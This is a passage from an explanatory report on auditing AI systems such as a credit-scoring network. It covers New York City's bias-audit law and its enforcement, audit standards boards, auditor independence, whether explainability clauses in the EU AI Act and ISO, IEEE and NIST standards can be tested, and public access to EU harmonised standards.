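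The audit consists mainly of calculating "impact ratios." For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. In Laux and Ruschemeier's interview example, the women's selection rate was 75% of the men's, which would give the women an impact ratio of 0.75. The auditor calculates these ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

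Two auditors with the same data should get the same ratios. They need only a table of candidates and outcomes, not access to the model, so the audit does not show why the model rejected anyone. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking it, although the employer might face a discrimination claim under another law.

By law, the auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or vendor. The employer can still choose and pay the auditor.

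For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. At most 18 of the employers, or fewer than 5%, had posted an audit report.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer needs an audit only if its tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's narrow definition, the tool's output must be the only factor, outweigh every other factor or be able to overrule a human conclusion. An employer that gives the score slightly less weight than an interview can decide that the law does not apply, and it need not publish that decision. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no published report has no tool, has a tool outside the law or has ignored the law.

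The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had received only two complaints about such tools in two years, and most of the comptroller's test calls about them to the city's helpline did not reach the right place. Candidates are in a poor position to complain, since an employer that ignores the law probably won't tell them it uses a tool.

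The department had also looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies under the same law and found at least 17 potential cases, though a closer investigation might clear some of them. The formula for the impact ratio is precise, but officials also need to know which employers have to use it.

### Who decides what an auditor asks?

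*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that a permanent body should maintain the rules for AI audits. It distinguishes standards for AI systems from standards for audits. "A bank's refusal letter must give the main reason" would be a standard for a system. "The auditor must choose 100 letters at random" would be a standard for an audit, and would stop the bank from handing over its 100 best letters.

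The main argument for an auditing board is that fixed standards go out of date. In less than a year, ChatGPT changed underlying models and gained the ability to handle images, so an audit designed for the first version would have missed much of what the later one could do. Published tests can also leak to the companies they are meant to test. A board could revise its methods as systems changed, and would examine the finished product, how the company develops its models, and whether its staff take safety seriously.

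Manheim and colleagues cite precedents from other industries. Financial auditors get extensive access to a company's internal records but keep them confidential. US drug regulators inspect manufacturers regularly and publish the results, and aviation authorities ask employees about safety culture. They also object to industry writing its own audit standards, because this lacks credibility. Manheim and colleagues acknowledge that companies can capture public standards bodies too, so a standards board's funding and membership would matter as much as its methods.

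A standards board could make audits more consistent by fixing sample sizes, deciding when black-box access is enough, and requiring auditors to report what they did not see. Someone would still have to decide how good an explanation must be, and neither accounting nor aviation provides an answer.

Sewandono's thesis shows how much auditors' questions vary without common rules. It compared 14 auditing frameworks published between 2018 and 2023, containing 595 questions. Frameworks from auditing and regulatory bodies averaged 75 questions, compared with 19 for those from academics and 16 for those from industry. Three auditors at a large Dutch accountancy firm told Sewandono that they assembled questions from several frameworks for each client and found it hard to decide which questions were relevant.

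The frameworks also cover documentation much more than explainability. Working back from the thesis's percentages, roughly 130 of the 595 questions concern documentation and only about 26 explainability. In NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, 47% of the items concern documentation and 1% explainability. A question can count towards several topics, and the labels depend on Sewandono's judgement, but a gap this large would probably remain after some relabelling.

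German experts had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier. *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues, 2022) drew on a workshop organised by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, an association of testing companies and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute. The paper proposed a "certification readiness matrix", which scores from 0 to 10 how well auditors can check each aspect of a system at each stage of its life. Traceability and risk management scored highest, because auditors could adapt methods they already used for other software. Interpretability scored among the lowest, along with security, safety and robustness.

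The scores were the experts' rough, intuitive estimates. They reflected the best result across ten workshop talks, so the typical system was probably harder to audit. The matrix also left out bias and human oversight, which would be central to an audit of the loan network. It is now mainly a historical record of what experts thought auditors could check before the AI Act existed.

### Cost, secrecy and independence

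Deeper audits are expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and levels 3 and 4 several million dollars a year. A leading AI company could easily afford this, but a small vendor of credit software might not. The usual solution is to match the audit's depth to the stakes. For example, an auditor could submit 3,000 invented loan applications, which takes little computing power, and request deeper access only if the results looked suspicious. This saves money, but the cheaper audit will miss some faults.

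An audit can also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion to lapse when those conditions change. If an auditor approved version 3.2 of the loan network, the approval would not carry over to version 3.3. Automated monitoring could flag the new version, while things that change more slowly, such as how managers make decisions, would need only periodic review.

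Companies also worry that access will expose their models to theft. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, so this is a serious objection to white-box access for frontier models. Auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored computers that block them from removing data. Brundage and colleagues also describe secure environments in which the auditor cannot copy the model and the company cannot watch the tests and prepare for them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software for this, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

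Trade secrets raise a similar problem, though auditors can often see confidential material that the public cannot. A bank could give an auditor its training data under a confidentiality agreement, send the full report to its board and regulator, and publish a summary. The summary should at least state what the auditor examined and what the bank withheld. If refusing access had no consequences, a company could get a better report by withholding evidence. Brundage and colleagues say that when a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can.

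It is harder to make an auditor independent of a client who pays the fee. The auditors Sewandono interviewed said that clients mainly wanted to manage their reputation and reassure stakeholders, and a firm that embarrasses its clients may attract less business. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, avoid relying on a few clients, and wait before moving between audit work and industry. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to fund the audit. Brundage and colleagues also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that inspects the accountants of listed companies. The government would have final approval of its standards.

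Rules like these reduce the pressure on auditors but don't remove it. Financial auditing already has many of them, yet Sewandono notes that established accountancy firms have still had scandals. A regulator doesn't depend on fees from the company, but it may have too few staff or, as in New York City, may not know where to look.

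## Which requirements can be tested, and which are too vague?

Even an independent auditor with full access to the loan network needs a requirement that the network could fail. Six questions help to show whether a requirement is definite enough:

1. Does it define the property, such as "interpretable"?
2. Does it name the people who are supposed to benefit?
3. Does it set a level that counts as enough?
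4. Does it name a test method?
5. Does it name the evidence that someone must keep?
6. Would two competent assessors, working separately on the same system, reach the same verdict?

The last question, whether assessors would agree, has to be considered separately from the others. "The bank must keep every score for two years" specifies no audience or test method, but assessors would rarely disagree about whether the bank had complied. "Nine out of ten applicants must find the refusal letter meaningful" specifies an audience and a level, yet the result would depend heavily on which applicants the assessor asked and how.

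### Eight clauses compared

The table applies the six questions to eight clauses. "Partly" means a clause settles the point for some systems or for some of its content. The answers are judgements about the wording, and the last column is a prediction, not a result from assessors trying the clauses on real systems.

| Clause | Property | Audience | Level | Test method | Evidence | Would assessors agree? |
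|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD transparency principle | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001, event logs | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| IEEE 7001, level 1 for end users | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mostly |
| NIST, MEASURE 2.9 | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| EU AI Act, Article 13(1) | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
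| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |

None of the eight clauses has a plain "yes" for its test method, and only the IEEE level has one for the level required.

The two logging clauses are fairly easy to test because an assessor can open and read a log. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a bank without any logs fails, but assessors could disagree about whether logging times and scores is enough without the applicants' data. Article 12 identifies the provider and the deployer as users of the logs, but specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification. For credit scoring, assessors would agree that the network can record events but might not agree that it records the relevant ones.

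The IEEE level comes closest to being testable, because an assessor can ask to see the user guide, and a clear one would probably be enough. Assessors would find it harder to agree about the higher levels, where the true reasons for a score matter. The standard also leaves buyers or regulators to decide which level a loan system must reach.

The OECD principle names affected people as its audience, but its conditions let the organisation decide how much to tell them. NIST defines explainability elsewhere in its framework and calls for documentation, but its outcome does not specify who the explanation is for.

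Article 86 is more testable than it looks. If two assessors sorted 100 letters by whether each describes both the system's role and the main elements of the decision, they would get similar results. They could still disagree about which letters are "clear and meaningful", and about whether a letter that mentions debts but not the applicant's district includes the main elements.

ISO/IEC TS 6254 has the most careful definitions and the longest list of audiences, and it describes several measures of how well people understand a system. But it sets no pass mark and leaves the choice of method open. This is reasonable for guidance, but a bank that wrote "the network must comply with TS 6254" into a purchase contract would have very little to enforce.

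### Article 13(1) at the bank

Article 13(1) has only one "yes" in the table, and that one is doubtful. In the earlier example, the vendor's instructions give repayment rates and warn that the network is less accurate for people under 25. Suppose the screen shows only the score, and a statistician and a discrimination lawyer separately assess whether the network is "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output".

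The statistician and the lawyer disagree first about the property. The statistician thinks interpreting a score means knowing what repayment rate it corresponds to, and the network passes. The lawyer thinks it also means knowing what lowered the score, and the network fails because neither the instructions nor the screen shows the 20-point deduction for the district. Schnurr's reading of the article supports the statistician, but the Act has no definition that would settle the matter.

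The output has to be interpretable by "deployers", and the deployer here is the bank. The bank's data team could easily use the table of repayment rates, but a newly hired loan officer might struggle with it. The article doesn't specify which of them has to be able to interpret the output.

The article requires systems to be "sufficiently" transparent but doesn't set a number. If 20 loan officers read the instructions and 14 can then explain correctly what a score of 58 means, the statistician might call 70% sufficient for a system that another officer double-checks, and the lawyer might disagree. Both can argue from the provider's and deployer's other obligations, because the article ties the degree of transparency to them.

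There is no prescribed test either, so the statistician could assess compliance by reading the instructions and the lawyer by interviewing staff. The vendor's technical documentation must assess which measures deployers need to interpret the output, but it need not include results showing that those measures worked. The two assessors can therefore reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake.

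A regulator could write something much tighter:

> At least 18 of 20 loan officers, chosen at random and given only the instructions, must correctly state the repayment rate for a given score and name a group for which the score is less accurate. The vendor must keep the questions and answers for ten years.

This covers the first five questions, but the assessors might still disagree because they would test different people. Suppose 85% of a large bank's officers would answer correctly. A random sample of 20 then has about a 40% chance of including at least 18 of them, so two assessors with separate samples would reach opposite verdicts almost half the time (2 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.48). With 200 officers and a pass mark of 180, the chance of passing falls to about 3%, and the assessors would disagree only about one time in twenty. Consistent verdicts therefore require a large enough sample as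 well as a precisely worded requirement, and few banks could spare 200 loan officers for a test.

A more basic fault of the tighter rule is that the network would pass it without anyone finding out about the district. The rule makes the statistician's reading testable but no longer covers the lawyer's concern.

### What researchers have found about vagueness

The largest recent survey of AI standards does not measure how many are vague. In *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, Schiff (2026) analysed 517 entries in the AI Standards Hub, a database run by the Alan Turing Institute in the UK, and sorted them by field, topic, type of standard and issuing body. ISO/IEC, IEEE and the International Telecommunication Union each account for more than 50 entries. Some entries are successive versions of one standard, so there are fewer than 517 separate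 standards. The field is crowded, and Schiff argues that companies struggle to tell which standards are authoritative and how they fit together.

Schiff's argument about vagueness comes from other research. "Transparency", for example, can mean revealing where the training data came from, publishing audit reports, explaining the model in detail, or just telling people that they are dealing with AI. A committee that tries to standardise such a word must choose between guidance too abstract to implement and a checklist that ignores much of the context.

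Schiff also distinguishes standards that prescribe a process from those that prescribe an outcome. An assessor can easily verify that a bank carried out an impact assessment, but the bank may have treated it as a formality. An outcome standard, such as a maximum error rate, lets the bank choose its methods but may be hard to audit and easy to game. According to Schiff, even technical documents on robustness and bias often don't set precise thresholds.

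In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) tried to make the Act's duties for high-risk systems checkable. They grouped these duties under 11 requirements, divided these into 48 smaller ones, and matched them with 66 verification activities. Most of the activities come from ISO standards, data-protection law and a manual for AI auditors. Where those sources had too little technical detail, they used well-known academic papers. They classified each activity as a "control", which checks a process or document, or a "test", which examines how the system behaves.

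Only 13 of the 66 activities are tests, and they are unevenly spread:

| Requirement | Activities | Of which tests |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | 7 | 5 |
| Transparency | 8 | 2 |
| Human oversight | 7 | 0 |
| Accountability, including auditability | 5 | 0 |
| Record-keeping | 4 | 0 |
| The other six requirements | 35 | 6 |
| Total | 66 | 13 |

Controls are the natural way to check records, but the absence of tests is more troubling for human oversight. One control is to assess whether operators can supervise the system and intervene, which an assessor could do by reading job descriptions. The mapping includes nothing like the test Langer and colleagues propose, in which officers review applications, some of which have wrong scores.

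The main explainability test checks that the system provides understandable explanations "using recognised local explanation techniques", such as feature attribution. The vendor could meet this by adding SHAP figures to the screen. The mapping sets no minimum for how faithful or stable the figures must be, or for how many loan officers must understand them. Under the six questions, it supplies part of a test method for Article 13 but no level. Buscemi and colleagues also overstate the law when they describe Article 13 as enabling users, regulators and auditors to understand a system's decision-making logic. Article 13(1) is about deployers interpreting the system's output.

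The researchers tried the mapping on a system that the Swedish vehicle maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on connected vehicles. Under explainability, they recorded that engineers use SHAP to check which inputs matter and that logical rules give further reasons. The case shows that a developer can fill in the mapping for a real product. Some entries describe work already done, such as tests with simulated attacks, while others are instructions for later, such as providing a datasheet. No two teams filled in the mapping separately, so the researchers' claim that it reduces uncertainty about the law remains untested. They also expect users in different sectors to break the duties down differently, so two assessors might start with different lists.

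*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* goes a step further and turns vagueness into a score. In it, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) set out 25 criteria for judging a country's whole collection of AI laws, strategies and guidance. The criteria include clarity, measurability, and transparency and explainability. An evaluator scores the items under each criterion from 1 to 5:

- 1: absent
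- 2: minimal or vague, with no specific commitment or responsible body
- 3: basic or partial, with important details missing
- 4: substantial and clear about how the commitment operates
- 5: comprehensive, with the responsible body, procedure and scope specified

Before scoring, the evaluator fixes a cutoff date and lists every document that counts. Each score needs a citation to the provision that supports it. If the evaluator can't tell whether a provision exists, perhaps because the guidance is in a language nobody on the team reads, the item is marked "not scorable" rather than given a 1.

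The scheme usefully separates detail from legal force. Singapore can score well for specifying a practice and get a different score for whether anyone has to follow it. Critics of "vague" rules often confuse the two, but NIST's voluntary texts contain far more detail about explanations than Article 13, which is binding.

Two evaluators could still score the same requirement differently. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires a plan for explaining a system's results and main criteria as far as is technically feasible. One evaluator might give this a 4 because it is clear who must explain what. Another might give it a 3 because the feasibility condition leaves the scope incomplete. This disagreement would change the overall score by only 0.05, because transparency and explainability is one of four criteria in a category worth 20% and so counts for 5% of the total. Averaging the scores also assumes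 that the steps between them are equal, and Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge that they may not be. Partly for this reason, they report results by category. They also say that several evaluators still need to test the scheme.

### Is open wording a fault?

There are good reasons to leave some details out of a law. Suppose a parliament in 2019 had required lenders to explain every refusal with LIME, then a popular method. A year later, Slack and colleagues showed that a developer could build a biased model whose LIME explanations looked harmless. Lenders would have had to keep using LIME until the parliament changed the law. A duty to make output interpretable doesn't go out of date in this way, and it can be applied differently for loan officers and radiologists.

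Precise measures can also draw attention away from what matters. Schiff warns that a system might pass every audit test and still fail the people it affects, just as the loan network would pass the quiz about repayment rates. Legislators also rarely have the time or expertise to settle technical questions. Schiff cites an analysis which found that more than 99% of major US laws from 1947 to 2016 delegated significant responsibility to agencies. The EU has done something similar since 1985, when its "New Approach" limited product laws to essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards.

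An objection to vague requirements such as "sufficiently transparent" is that someone still has to decide what they mean. The vendor of a credit-scoring system assesses itself, so it chooses the definition, and it would have to pay to meet a stricter one. An applicant who is refused credit has no part in that decision and will probably never hear of it.

If a standards committee decides instead, every vendor at least faces the same requirement. But how much a loan officer or an applicant ought to understand is not only a technical question. Schiff describes the shift from elected legislators to "relatively opaque (and sometimes captured) technical bodies", and quotes a 2024 paper by Laux and colleagues in which policymakers "kick the can down the road". Commercial pressure may then weaken the standard further, since a simple, undemanding one can suit both companies and their auditors.

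Both sides have a point, but about different parts of a requirement. Leaving the explanation method open is easy to defend, because methods change quickly. Leaving the audience open is much harder to defend, because legislators could have written "the people who use the output to make decisions" instead of "deployers" without knowing what explanation techniques would exist in 2030. The case for leaving the required level open falls between these two. A single pass mark for lending and radiology would make little sense, but a law could require someone to set and publish one for each field.

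As a compromise, Schiff proposes using numbers where they fit, as with carbon emissions, and structured processes where they don't, as with effects on justice. Schiff leaves open which parts of AI governance suit which approach, and making that choice is most of the difficulty with interpretability.

### Who fills the gap in Europe

The EU's harmonised standards are supposed to be far more definite than the articles they support. The European Commission described the checklist it will use to review them in a reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Under the checklist, a standard should be clear enough "to leave no room for arbitrary choices", and its tests should be reproducible and make it possible to verify compliance objectively. These criteria resemble the third, fourth and sixth questions above.

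Two other items on the checklist make this difficult for Article 13. A standard should avoid interpreting legal requirements, but nobody can write a reproducible test of whether deployers can "interpret" an output without first deciding what the word means. Requirements should also concern the product rather than the competence of the company behind it. A quiz for loan officers measures the network's instructions and the officers' ability together. The committee could perhaps avoid this by specifying a standard panel of readers, so that differences in results came mainly from the product.

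The Commission tried out the checklist in February 2025, when about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards for the AI Act. The main problems they found were with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that falls short of the law, and the European Parliament or a member state can object to a standard after it has been cited. But the Commission says it has no power to intervene in the technical content of a standard that meets the legal aims. So if the Commission considered pass marks of 70% and 90% both adequate, the committee could choose either.

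Outsiders cannot easily find out who is making these choices. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and release the committee's minutes and working documents.

The Commission replied that it could not see the affiliations either. The online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, and a code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about who said what. The Commission pointed to a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. That is some evidence against the complaint, but the results are behind a login, and "independents" might include consultants with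 industry clients. A count of experts also doesn't show who writes the drafts. The Commission argued, reasonably, that the work needs technical knowledge from industry, and noted that consumer and trade-union organisations take part with EU funding. An association of small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of their work. She also encouraged it to press those bodies to be more open and made a series of suggestions, which do not oblige CEN and CENELEC to name anyone.

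### Who can read the result

People may have to pay to find out what a finished standard requires. A refused applicant who wanted to know whether the bank's network met the standard on transparency would normally have to buy a copy. The EU Court of Justice weakened this barrier on 5 March 2024 in a case brought by two non-profit organisations, Right to Know and Public.Resource.Org, and often called the Malamud case after the latter's founder. The Commission had refused to give them copies of several harmonised standards, and a lower court had agreed. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment, holding that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

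The ruling left open whether the EU must now publish such standards in full or only release them on request, and whether they are still under copyright (Verfassungsblog, 2024). CEN and CENELEC said that the judgment did not affect their copyright, while the applicants' lawyers expected "a full reset of the European Standardisation System" (Euronews, 2024). A lot of money depends on the answer because the standards organisations rely on sales to finance their work, as *Is it really all about the money* points out.

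The European Commission considers a standard part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it, so it reads the ruling as not covering drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. It says it must normally refuse requests for these because releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Anyone can comment on a draft during its public enquiry, but the discussions that produced it stay closed. On the Commission's reading, the public has a right to see the definition of "interpret" only after the committee has settled it.

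European standards often adopt or refer to international standards. In December 2024, ISO and IEC sued the Commission over the disclosure of their standards. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-631/24* (2025), they argue that the Commission should have consulted them, assessed the public interest in international standards separately from harmonised ones, and considered the effect on international relations. The case matters for AI because the European draft on logging relies on ISO/IEC 24970. If the Malamud ruling covers only the European text, a reader could get that text for free and still have to buy the international standard to understand it.

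The Commission proposed a new standardisation regulation in October 2026. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists access to harmonised standards and uncertainty about their legal status among the problems behind the revision. The proposal includes clearer deadlines and rules on when the Commission can use common specifications as a back-up, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). It is meant to cut the average time for producing a standard from six years to four. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text, so the vendor of the loan network should not count on it before December 2027.
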